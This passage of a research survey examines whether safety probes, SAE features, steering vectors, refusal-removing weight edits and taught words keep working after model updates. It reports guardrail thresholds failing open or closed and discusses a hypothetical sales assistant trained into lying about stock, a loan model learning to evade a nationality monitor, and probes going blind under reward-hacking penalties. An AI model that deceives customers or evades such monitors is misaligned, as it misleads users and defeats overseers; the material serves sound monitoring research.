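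After 1,000 training steps, each of these stable features was already active on much the same texts as at the end of training, but its direction still bore little resemblance to the final one. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also change features' directions but not the texts that activate them, though they have not tested this.

The prediction seems to contradict Galichin and colleagues, who found that the same features became active on different texts. But with a frozen SAE, researchers cannot distinguish a change in a concept's direction from a change in which texts the model groups together. If fine-tuning turns the direction, the old feature becomes less active on the concept's texts and other features take its place, even if the model still groups those texts together. To separate the two changes, researchers could train new SAEs on the updated model, match their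 features to the old ones by activating texts, and compare the result with the match between two SAEs trained on the old model. If Stecher and colleagues are right, engineers could carry many labels over by finding the new features that respond to the same texts. Probes and steering vectors that kept using the old directions would still get worse.

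## Do probes used as monitors still work after an update?

The measured drop in a frozen probe's performance depends on the update and on whether engineers check how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones or how many prompts it flags at the old threshold. Duan mainly tested the ranking and found that fine-tuning often damages it. Shire and Kim found that the old threshold can fail badly even when the ranking hardly changes.

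### How often probes lose their ranking

Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect harmful prompts, personal data, high-stakes situations and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. Each probe used fewer than 600 training examples and read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and scored the same test prompts with the unchanged probes.

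Five of the updates were kinds of quantization. Six used LoRA, a common form of adapter fine-tuning, with training data on general instructions, safety or privacy. For each subject, Duan tested the adapter both as a separate part and merged into the weights. The last update used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a 4-bit model. Duan repeated the tests at six layers, with five probes trained on different samples of the data. Three kinds of quantization had no public version for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, probe, update and layer.

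Duan called a drop large if AUROC fell by at least 0.05. Quantization caused a large drop in about 2% of cells, LoRA in 43% and QLoRA in 54%. AUROC fell below 0.70, Duan's minimum for a usable probe, in about 14% of cells after each kind of fine-tuning, but in none of the 840 quantization cells. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the changed weights, not from how the model ran.

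The quantization result is compatible with Duan's other study, which found that rounding can damage most of an SAE's features. That study used cruder rounding and counted a feature as lost if its activity on ordinary text changed moderately. A probe, by contrast, keeps its AUROC as long as it ranks the prompts in roughly the same order.

The four kinds of probe differed greatly. The table gives medians over all twelve updates. The fourth column shows the change in the share of positive examples a probe detects when engineers choose a new threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate.

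| What the probe detects | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in share caught | Cells with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

A third of these cells come from quantization, which caused only 16 large drops in total. So after fine-tuning alone, the personal-data probes must have had a large drop in more than 80% of cells. Duan suggests that these probes depend on fine details of the text that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuned versions had also learned to rewrite text to remove personal data.

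The high-stakes probes show that even a small fall in AUROC can matter. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a guardrail uses a strict one, and at strict thresholds the share of positive examples these probes caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

Safety training left the refusal-compliance probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour does not always spoil the probe for it. However, despite the probes' name, their training labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refused them. Duan trained them on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as the question about killing a Python process. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous study of compressed models in which a harm probe's steady AUROC did not guarantee that the model still refused.

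The percentages are less precise than 2,520 cells would suggest, because the cells come from only 84 combinations of model, probe type and update, each of which Duan measured 30 times with overlapping training data. The QLoRA figure comes from one set of safety data and two models, so its published margin of error, 47% to 60%, is probably too narrow. The gap between quantization and fine-tuning is too large for this imprecision to explain. It appears in both models, and it remains with any cut-off for a large drop from 0.03 to 0.07.

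The ranking of the four probe types is less certain. Shire and Kim cite average AUROC losses of 0.051 to 0.097 for ordinary XSTest probes after refusal training, from Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, a study of probes that use anchor examples. By that measure, the probe type that held up best in Duan's tests is fairly fragile.

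Duan also retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that the models still distinguished the two groups of prompts but along a different direction. Duan's repairs without new labels support this explanation. Similarly, *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that new truth probes fitted to OLMo-3 models made fewer errors after post-training than before it, whatever the number of training labels. But a refitted probe can separate the original test groups well and still respond to a somewhat different concept, as the example of rude prompts showed.

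### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with hundreds of probes may not be able to recheck them all immediately after an update. Duan therefore tried to predict each probe's loss before scoring the updated model. The predictor used the kind of update, the probe's subject and layer, its accuracy on the old model, and measures such as how far apart the two groups of activations were. Duan compared it with lookup tables that gave the average loss in similar cells.

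| What Duan kept out of training | Best lookup table | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates, such as QLoRA | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One type of probe | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The figures are rank correlations between the predicted and actual changes in AUROC. The lookup tables did fairly well, so engineers can predict much of the damage just from knowing that fine-tuning is riskier than quantization and that personal-data probes are fragile. The learned predictor still helped decide what to check first. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, using it to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

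The predictor gained least on a new model, and Duan had only two models to learn from. Its predictions are therefore weakest for a company about to switch to an untested model. Duan recommends using them to decide which probes to check first, not which ones to skip.

### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

Shire and Kim froze the threshold along with the probe, as the chatbot company did. They examined 16 public model updates, two of them with a second set of prompts, for a total of 18 cells. In each, they used the layer that had worked best before the update and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

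In the worst case, the update from Mistral's 7B base model to its chat version, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and AUROC changed by no more than that in any of the 18 cells. None of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

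The table shows seven of the cells. Shire and Kim averaged each ratio over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the average ratio for the first Mistral update is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
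| OLMo 2 7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

Ten of the 18 guardrails failed closed, meaning that their false-positive rate at least doubled. In all ten, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, so a team that checked only the detection rate would have thought the update was an improvement. One guardrail failed open, catching half as many harmful prompts after Mistral's chat model moved from v0.1 to v0.2, although its AUROC fell by only 0.004. One case is too few to estimate how common such failures are.

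Comparing the models' activations gave no reliable warning either. One common measure, centred kernel alignment, resembles Laakso and Cottrell's comparison of distances and equals 1 for a perfect match. It was at least 0.993 at every layer between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, even though false alarms tripled.

Eight of the ten guardrails that failed closed were among the nine in Shire and Kim's first group of updates. Those updates all started from base models, and the researchers gave the chat versions raw prompts without the usual chat template. The second group consisted mostly of updates from one chat model to another, and the researchers used each chat model's own template. In that group, two of the nine guardrails failed closed and one failed open. Three failures in nine is probably the better guide to a routine upgrade, especially since Shire and Kim chose the second group by a rule they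 had fixed in advance. But nine updates are a small sample, and no model had more than 9 billion parameters.

Even the direction of a failure can depend on how the probe reads the model. Shire and Kim's main tests averaged the activations over many tokens. In the second group, when they used only the last token, the guardrail for the chat version of Llama 3 failed open instead of closed after the move to Llama 3.1. They also chose the layers again for this test, so the choice of token may not be the only reason.

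The number of failures also depends on the target rate. When the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, only five guardrails failed closed and one failed open. The other five that had failed closed at 1% were now just under the limit, with false-positive rates 1.6 to 1.8 times as high as before.

The false-positive rate can also stay fairly stable on ordinary harmless prompts while rising sharply on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, it rose by only 17% on the usual test prompts but more than doubled on XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding ones. Engineers who set a threshold on everyday traffic would miss this unless they also kept a set of such prompts for testing.

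### Why the false-positive rate moves

Shire and Kim explain most of the change with two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the scores of harmless prompts. Their two-moment model takes each old score s and turns it into

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it. The model then counts how many of the transformed scores reach the old threshold. In other words, it assumes that the update shifted and stretched the whole distribution without otherwise changing its shape.

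The earlier worked example, in which every score s became 1.2s + 0.5, fits this assumption exactly. Adding 0.5 alone would have raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. Stretching the scores by a factor of 1.2 as well raised it to 6.4%. The stretch matters so much because the threshold lies in the tail of the distribution, where a small increase in spread puts many more prompts above the threshold.

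Before they had scores for the second group of updates, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the two-moment model would fit them. They then tested it at seven layers for each of the nine updates, which gave 63 cases. In 57 of these, the modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change. A model with only the shift did so in 46. But the rate had barely changed in many of the cases, which made it easier to match. In the 22 cases where it had clearly changed, the two-moment model was within the same factor in 17 and the shift-only model in 9. The two-moment model needs scores from the updated model, so it can be used to explain a change but not to forecast one.

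### Checking a probe without new labels

The same two numbers give a quick test for an updated guardrail. Engineers run the harmless prompts they used to set the threshold through the new model and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the scores. Treating the scores as a bell curve, they estimate how the false-positive rate has changed:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where T is the old threshold and Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z. The test raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, G is 0.064/0.01, or 6.4. Nobody has to label any new prompts, because the company already knows that the stored ones are harmless.

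Shire and Kim tried the test on 156 combinations of update and layer from their first group. It flagged 92% of the combinations whose false-positive rate had changed by a factor of two or more, and correctly passed 90% of the others. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria flagged 2% of the combinations with changes that large. The 156 combinations come from only seven updates, and neighbouring layers tend to behave alike, so these percentages could be quite different for other models.

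Counting the stored prompts above the old threshold worked about as well, flagging 94% of the damaged cells and passing 89% of the rest. Counting makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target it depends on about ten of them, while the estimate from the mean and standard deviation uses all 1,000. A general statistical test for any difference between the old and new scores was a poor substitute because it flagged nearly half of the undamaged cells along with 97% of the damaged ones. Scores can change in many ways that don't affect the tail.

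Neither the estimate nor the count uses harmful prompts, so both can miss a serious loss of detection. When the direction for harm turned by 60 degrees in the earlier example, the probe caught far fewer harmful prompts, but the harmless scores stayed the same, so G would be 1. Duan's criteria would detect this failure, because AUROC fell by more than 0.1. Engineers therefore need to test the threshold with harmless prompts and the ranking with labelled prompts of both kinds. They can also count how many of those harmful prompts the probe still catches at the old threshold.

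### Why the two studies got different results

Separating the ranking from the threshold resolves part of the disagreement, but Shire and Kim's probes also lost less AUROC than Duan's. Shire and Kim's median loss was about 0.009 in nine LoRA runs on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cells. They cannot tell whether the model, the data, the task or the amount of training caused the difference.

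The choice of layer probably explains some of the gap. Duan gave six layers equal weight, while Shire and Kim reported results from the layer where the probe had worked best. At other layers, they found AUROC losses of up to 0.106 after public updates. Their probes were also trained on over five times as many examples as Duan's and averaged activations over many tokens, which may have made them less sensitive to small changes. Tsatsos, who also chose the best layers and averaged over several tokens, found that probes for harmful prompts kept nearly all their AUROC after much heavier updates.

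The nine Mistral runs also show that a brief update can make a probe's false-positive rate badly wrong. Three runs used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and six used safety data. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the safety datasets, the rate was typically wrong by a factor of about 10, compared with about 1.6 after 25 steps on Alpaca. Training for 100 or 400 steps produced smaller errors than training for 25. Shire and Kim interpret the results as a sign that the safety data moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe.

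These runs used one starting model and one training run per setting, so the exact factors may not carry over. They still make Duan's refusal-compliance result less reassuring, because those probes kept their ranking after safety training, but Duan did not test whether a fixed threshold would have kept its false-positive rate.

### Following a probe through post-training

Checkpoints from the middle of training can show when a probe starts to fail. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed probes for a simple memory task. Each prompt paired several items with words, such as "lock" with "balance" and "mutex" with "queue". After some distracting text, the model had to give the word paired with one of the items, and a probe predicted that word from the activations. This isn't a safety concept, but the correct answer is never in doubt.

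Ravulapalli and Chadha applied a probe from the base model to checkpoints of an OLMo 3 7B model as it learned to code through reinforcement learning. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. When the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, accuracy fell to 79.2%, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss, far less than the 98% in Duan's tests. Either the later model held less information about the answer, or the information was harder for a linear probe to read. They say their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

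Their result also limits what we can conclude from Tsatsos's preliminary run, in which reinforcement learning hardly moved the activations. Enough reinforcement learning can evidently make a probe stale, at least in their one training run. Part of the loss may be impossible to recover, so a refitted probe's score is a better baseline than the old probe's original score.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a base model learns to imitate example answers, seems to bring the biggest change. In OLMo 2 7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% at this stage and then levelled off. Shire and Kim found that the false-positive rate rose almost sixfold after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 5% or 6% at each of the next two stages.

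The sixfold rise may partly reflect the switch from raw text to a chat template, which happened at the same stage. But Shire and Kim also cite two anonymous studies that fit the pattern. One finds that most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes in OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B appears after the supervised stage. The other finds that a threshold moves less when developers update a model that has already been through post-training, although it also concludes that safety probes trained on the base model withstand later training best. Because the threshold drifts even when these probes still rank inputs reliably, an auditor who fits a probe to a base model should expect to set a new threshold after supervised fine-tuning.

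### When the model's own standard changes

Training could also change what a model treats as acceptable, so that a probe for deception stops firing even though the model still misleads people. In this case the model has changed while people's definition of deception has not, which is the reverse of the earlier example in which the company changed its definition of harm.

Suppose a company trains an AI sales assistant by rewarding it for closing sales. The assistant learns to tell customers that only two items are left when the warehouse holds hundreds. A "deception" probe flagged such claims early in training but no longer does. This change has at least four possible explanations, which call for different responses.

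If a deception probe stops working after an update, the simplest explanation is that the direction for deception has moved, as in most of Duan's tests. A probe refitted on clearly labelled examples would then work again.

Another possible explanation is that the probe never detected deception itself. It might have responded to signs that an answer broke the assistant's rules, which usually accompanied lies. Once training had made these sales claims normal, the signs disappeared, even though the assistant still represented the claims as false. In that case, the update exposed a label that was already wrong, like the labels on Fomin and colleagues' probes, which mostly detected topics.

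It is also possible that the assistant has come to believe the claims. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *Believe It or Not* that training can do something like this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that supported a false fact, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and on an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model then used such facts in practical tasks and defended them in debates with another model. Linear probes often showed that the fine-tuned model represented these facts much like things it really knew.

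If a probe for false statements stopped responding to the claim about cakes, it might still be accurate, because the model would now represent that claim as true. But false claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were easier to dislodge, and the model's activations still distinguished them from genuine knowledge.

Finally, the claim may have become a habit. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They contrast it with conditioned behaviour, such as a dog whining at the door because it has learned that this gets it into the garden. In one of their examples, a model that evaluates loan applications was rewarded in training for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any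 mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have planned to fool the monitor, or just acquired a tendency to write harsher summaries of some applications.

By this definition, an assistant that believes its false claims or repeats them out of habit is not strategically deceptive, so a probe for deceptive intent would be correct not to flag it. But customers would still be misled, so the probe has failed if the company takes the label to mean "customers may be receiving false information". Whether the label is still correct depends on whether it refers to the model's intentions or to the effect on people, a difference that may not have mattered before the update.

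Changing the situation can help tell these explanations apart. If the company asks the assistant to write a stock report from the same warehouse data and the report gives the right number, the assistant probably hasn't come to believe its own sales claims. The company could also tell the assistant that the customer can see the stock figures. If the assistant then stops making the claim, it is responding to what the customer knows, but if it continues, it is more likely to be acting out of habit.

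Neither test is conclusive. Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so two contradictory answers do not prove that one was a lie. They also note that researchers often get examples of deception by putting a model in a fictional scenario, and it is unclear whether playing a deceptive character counts as deceiving anyone. An update that changed how the model plays such roles could change a probe's test scores without affecting how honest the model is with real customers.

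A probe is probably more likely to stop working if developers use its score as a penalty during training. In one run in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the model never learned to cheat, but the probe still stopped flagging almost anything and would probably have missed cheating later.

The sales company at least has warehouse records, which do not depend on what the model believes or intends. It can use them to label a new set of the assistant's claims as true or false and fit another probe. If that probe works, the model still distinguishes its false claims from its true ones. The company can then replace the old probe with this one and give it a narrower label, such as "false claim about stock". If no probe can separate the two groups, the company must check the claims against the records directly and retrain the assistant.

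## Do steering vectors and taught words keep their effect?

A probe only has to detect a concept correctly, but a control handle also has to change the model's behaviour. After an update, engineers therefore need to check that the model still represents the concept along the handle's direction, that pushing in that direction still produces the labelled behaviour, and that the push has no new side effects.

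A probe can still detect a concept along a direction after steering along that direction has stopped working. Suppose a company makes its chatbot less flattering by subtracting 3 units of a direction v from the activations at one layer. To a first approximation, this changes flattery in the output by −3(u · v), where u is the direction in the activations that makes the later layers produce flattery. If v = (1, 0) and u = (1, 0), flattery falls by 3. Suppose fine-tuning then changes only the later layers, so that the direction for flattery becomes (0.2, 0.9) and the direction for refusals, which used to be (0, 1), becomes (−0.5, 0.8). Subtracting the same vector now reduces flattery by only 0.6 and increases refusals by 1.5. A flattery probe at the steered layer would still give the same text the same score, because the layers up to that point have not changed.

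### A weight edit that outlasts its effect

Engineers can build steering into a model's weights instead of adding a vector each time the model runs. Let W be a weight matrix whose output is added to the activations, and let d be a steering direction of length 1. Replacing W with W − a·d(dᵀW) removes a share a of W's output along d, and changing the minus sign to a plus strengthens that output instead. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters this way, then trained them further without freezing any weights. An earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

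One edit removed or weakened the direction for refusal, so the models mostly complied with harmful requests. The other strengthened a direction for brevity. The researchers then trained the edited models on OpenOrca, a general collection of example answers, or by reinforcement learning with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The table shows averages over the five models. "Effect kept" is 100% if the behaviour stayed at its edited level and 0% if it returned to its original level.

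| Edit and later training | Original | After the edit | After training | Effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal, then example answers | 90% refused | 6% | 61% | 31% |
| Less refusal, then reinforcement learning | 90% refused | 6% | 7% | 98% |
| More brevity, then example answers | 108 tokens | 61 | 69 | 73% |
| More brevity, then reinforcement learning | 108 tokens | 61 | 59 | 103% |

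Training on example answers brought back much of the refusal, even though only about 0.1% of OpenOrca's examples are refusals. The models differed widely. Llama 3 8B kept 56% of the edit's effect, while SOLAR-10.7B ended up refusing slightly more often than it had originally.

The loss was a little less complete than these figures suggest. When Glass and colleagues gave the unedited models the same training, those models refused 94% of harmful requests, compared with 61% for the edited ones. Even SOLAR refused less often with the edit (62%) than without it (79%).

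The edit itself hardly changed. The length of dᵀW measures how strongly the weights write along the steering direction, so the researchers calculated how much of the original length had come back:

recovery = (length after training − length after the edit) / (original length − length after the edit).

Over 20 runs, an average of 0.4% of the original length came back, and never as much as 2%. In the runs where refusal returned most strongly, about 1% of the length and 69% of the behaviour came back. Training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions, but these changes were nearly at right angles to the pattern of weights that the edit had removed, so they did little to restore it.

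An auditor who inspected only the weights would find the edit in place and might conclude that the model still behaved as intended. The models probably learned another way to refuse. Glass and colleagues suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal, but they did not steer with it again to check.

They attribute the losses to training data that worked against the edit. This fits the difference between refusal and brevity, since OpenOrca contains some refusals and few examples that encourage long-windedness. But they didn't vary the share of refusals, and the two kinds of training used different data, so we can't tell from the table whether reinforcement learning generally weakens edits less.

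### Using a vector on a related model

Many teams store a steering vector outside the model and could apply it to the next version. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested this kind of reuse on models with the same width and number of layers. For each model, they trained one vector per layer by rewarding correct answers to maths problems, and kept the original weights frozen. They then inserted each model's vectors into related models. In the table, 100% is the improvement a model gets from its own vectors, 0% is no improvement, and a negative figure means the borrowed vectors made the model worse.

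| Model receiving the vectors | Vectors from base model | Vectors from chat model | Vectors from maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | 100% | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B chat | 94% | 100% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B maths | 36% | 21% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 100% | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B chat | 55% | 100% | −34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B maths | 32% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 100% | 28% | – |
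| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 74% | 100% | – |

Vectors from base models are the most relevant to updates, because developers usually start from a base model and train it further. These vectors kept 55% to 94% of their value in the chat models, but only about a third in the maths models. Vectors from the chat models kept 28% to 38% of their value in the base models. Success in one related model was also a poor predictor of success in another. For example, the 7B maths model's vectors worked fairly well in the base model, but in the chat model they were worse than no vectors at all.

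A vector can raise these accuracy scores without improving reasoning, so labelling it "better reasoning" could be misleading. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of the 7B maths model, it mainly made the model begin its answers with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured opening was "Step". An update that changed how a model opens its answers could therefore remove much of such a vector's benefit without affecting how well the model reasons.

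Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured the labelled behaviour as well as accuracy. Their vector represents reflection, which means pausing to check or reconsider a step. Earlier work had located such pauses by searching for words like "wait". Zhuang and colleagues restarted a small DeepSeek model ten times from each of 541 places identified this way, and at 93% of them it did not reliably pause again. They built their vector from the places where it did, and subtracted it to reduce unproductive reflection.

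On 500 maths problems, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 60.8% to 78.4%. The researchers then used the same vector, unchanged, on two other models of the same size and architecture. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 81.6% in the first and from 72.6% to 81.2% in the second. The average number of words that signal reflection fell from 77 to 40 in the first and from 35 to 15 in the second, so the vector still had the effect its label described.

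This is the most encouraging result for reusing vectors, but it comes from three small models and one kind of task. Zhuang and colleagues limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, so part of the improvement may have come from shorter reasoning that fit within the limit. They didn't build separate vectors for the other two models, so it's unclear how much better such vectors would have worked.

### Old directions in a trained model

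Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied a much longer stretch of training. They used contrasting texts to build vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The earliest vectors, from within the first 0.22% of pretraining, had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, though later vectors generally had stronger effects.

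So a direction can change a great deal while the old version stays useful. In the weight-editing study, the edit stayed almost the same but lost much of its effect. Comparing vectors or weights before and after an update could mislead engineers in both cases, so they need to measure the effect on behaviour.

Steering strength also has to be comparable. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled it to the typical size of each model's activations, because this size varied widely during pretraining. Even then, the evil and sycophantic vectors had less effect after OLMo's preference training than after the supervised fine-tuning before it. An engineer who kept the old strength might find the vector too weak, even though its direction still worked.

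The result did not hold for every trait in a second model, Apertus-8B. Vectors for evil taken before the model had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version, although early vectors for the other traits generally still worked.

The content behind each label also changed. The researchers classified the texts used to build the "evil" vectors and found that sadism, meaning harm for pleasure, became more common early in OLMo's pretraining. In the "sycophantic" texts, avoiding direct discussion of problematic views became less common. A test that rated only how evil or sycophantic answers were overall would miss these changes.

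A model may still have a concept after an update even if engineers can't build a vector for it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when the standard procedure could not extract one trait direction from a model, a vector from a related fine-tuned version recovered it. The study leaves open whether fine-tuning changes which traits are easy to steer.

### The same label under different personas

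A steering vector's effect can change without any model update, because a chat model can be prompted to adopt different personas. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, builds vectors for traits such as assertiveness while the model plays different characters. Each trait's vector varied with the character, and these differences correlated with differences in steering effects and probe accuracy. Most teams build their tools on the default assistant persona, so the tools may work less well when a user has persuaded the model to adopt another.

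*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a vector on the default assistant's preferences between tasks, then used it to steer the model while it played six personas. Steering towards or away from a task moved the chance that a persona chose it between about 5% and 95%, so the label "preference" seemed to hold for all six. In open-ended writing, however, the same vector could make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, so "more of the current persona" would be a better label for that use.

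This complicates comparisons between model versions. If an update makes the default assistant warmer or more cautious, a trait vector may have a different effect because the default persona has changed, even if the model still represents the trait the same way under each persona. Engineers could test the vector with the same persona prompts in both versions and check whether its effect differs more between versions than it did among personas in the old model.

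### How a model learns a new word

Steering changes a model's activations directly, whereas a neologism works through the prompt, like any other word. Hewitt and colleagues train and test one in five steps:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary and start it off with the vector of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. Collect pairs of answers to ordinary questions. One answer in each pair shows the concept, for instance flattery, and the other is the model's usual answer. End each question with a request for "a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
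3. Adjust the new word's vector until the model favours the first kind of answer, and keep everything else in the model frozen.
4. Ask the model what the word means.
5. Put the model's description in place of the word in new prompts, and measure whether the behaviour is the same.

They call the fourth step self-verbalization and the fifth plug-in evaluation. The fifth is necessary because a model can easily make up a plausible meaning for a word. In the main experiments, they taught Gemma-3-4B-IT seven words, each with 2,100 training examples based on 700 questions. They asked the model for synonyms and gave it a questionnaire of twelve open questions. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one longer description.

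The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers each method closed. For example, the usual answers scored 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the training answers scored 8.5, so an answer scoring 5.05 would close half the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
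| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did well on average, but the word for frequent use of "like" shows that a model can learn a habit without being able to describe it well. Even the 32% may overstate how well Gemma described the habit. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often Gemma wrote "like" in the questionnaire and put that in the description.

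A description can also score high without meaning the same thing as the word. The description for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself. It told the model to sound enthusiastic and confused, or else to be brief and unhelpful, often by giving a random word or a string of characters. Such answers are wrong, but in a different way from a plausible answer that contains a false fact, which is much more dangerous to a user.

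### Synonyms that only machines understand

The "lack" example from the start of the report is what Hewitt and colleagues call a machine-only synonym, a word that people see as unrelated to a behaviour but that causes it in a model. In other examples, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery, and asking for a "tiny" answer closed 24% of the gap for wrong answers.

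Some of these synonyms may come more from the vector each word started with than from the concept it was trained to represent. The word for wrong answers started with the vector for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for short answers started with the vector for "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". Asking for an "accurate" answer, without the new word, closed 27% of the gap for short answers.

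Another possible explanation is that any unusual request makes a model answer differently, just as strong steering in almost any direction does. The results suggest this isn't the full explanation, because among the synonyms for single-sentence answers, "statement" closed 86% of the gap but "record" closed none of it. A larger set of unrelated adjectives would be a better control, especially for "lack", which was compared with prompts that didn't ask for any particular kind of answer.

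Neologisms may be most useful for concepts that have no everyday name. In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, one each for shorter answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability. With the third word, 67% of Gemma's answers met the goal, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The new words also worked better than examples when a prompt asked for all three qualities at once.

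The meaning of the third word depends on two models. Gemma has to respond to it, and Gemini's probabilities define what it should mean. If Google replaced that version of Gemini, the word could keep its effect on Gemma and still be out of date.

### Taught words after an update

Apparently no one has published a test of whether a taught word keeps its effect after an ordinary update. Africa and Holmes (2026) ran the closest test in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They kept a taught word's vector fixed while fine-tuning the model on data containing the word, and found that the word's effect changed greatly. Most updates would not train on the word, so they might change its effect less.

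Soft prompts offer some indirect evidence. Like neologisms, they are trained vectors that a frozen model receives as part of its input, but people don't use them as words in a sentence. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts of one to three vectors that help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialised images, such as aerial photographs. The researchers also loaded these vectors into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, without retraining them. The vectors raised the newer model's average score from 9.9 to 10.7 out of 100, which is about 17% of the way to the 14.7 that the original model reached with them. They made the newer model's results worse on 7 of the 20 sets of images.

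Unlike a taught word's vector, a written description doesn't depend on the shape of the model, and anyone can type it into any chat model, including one they can reach only through a company's website. The "lack" result suggests that even an odd description can sometimes work in another model from the same company.

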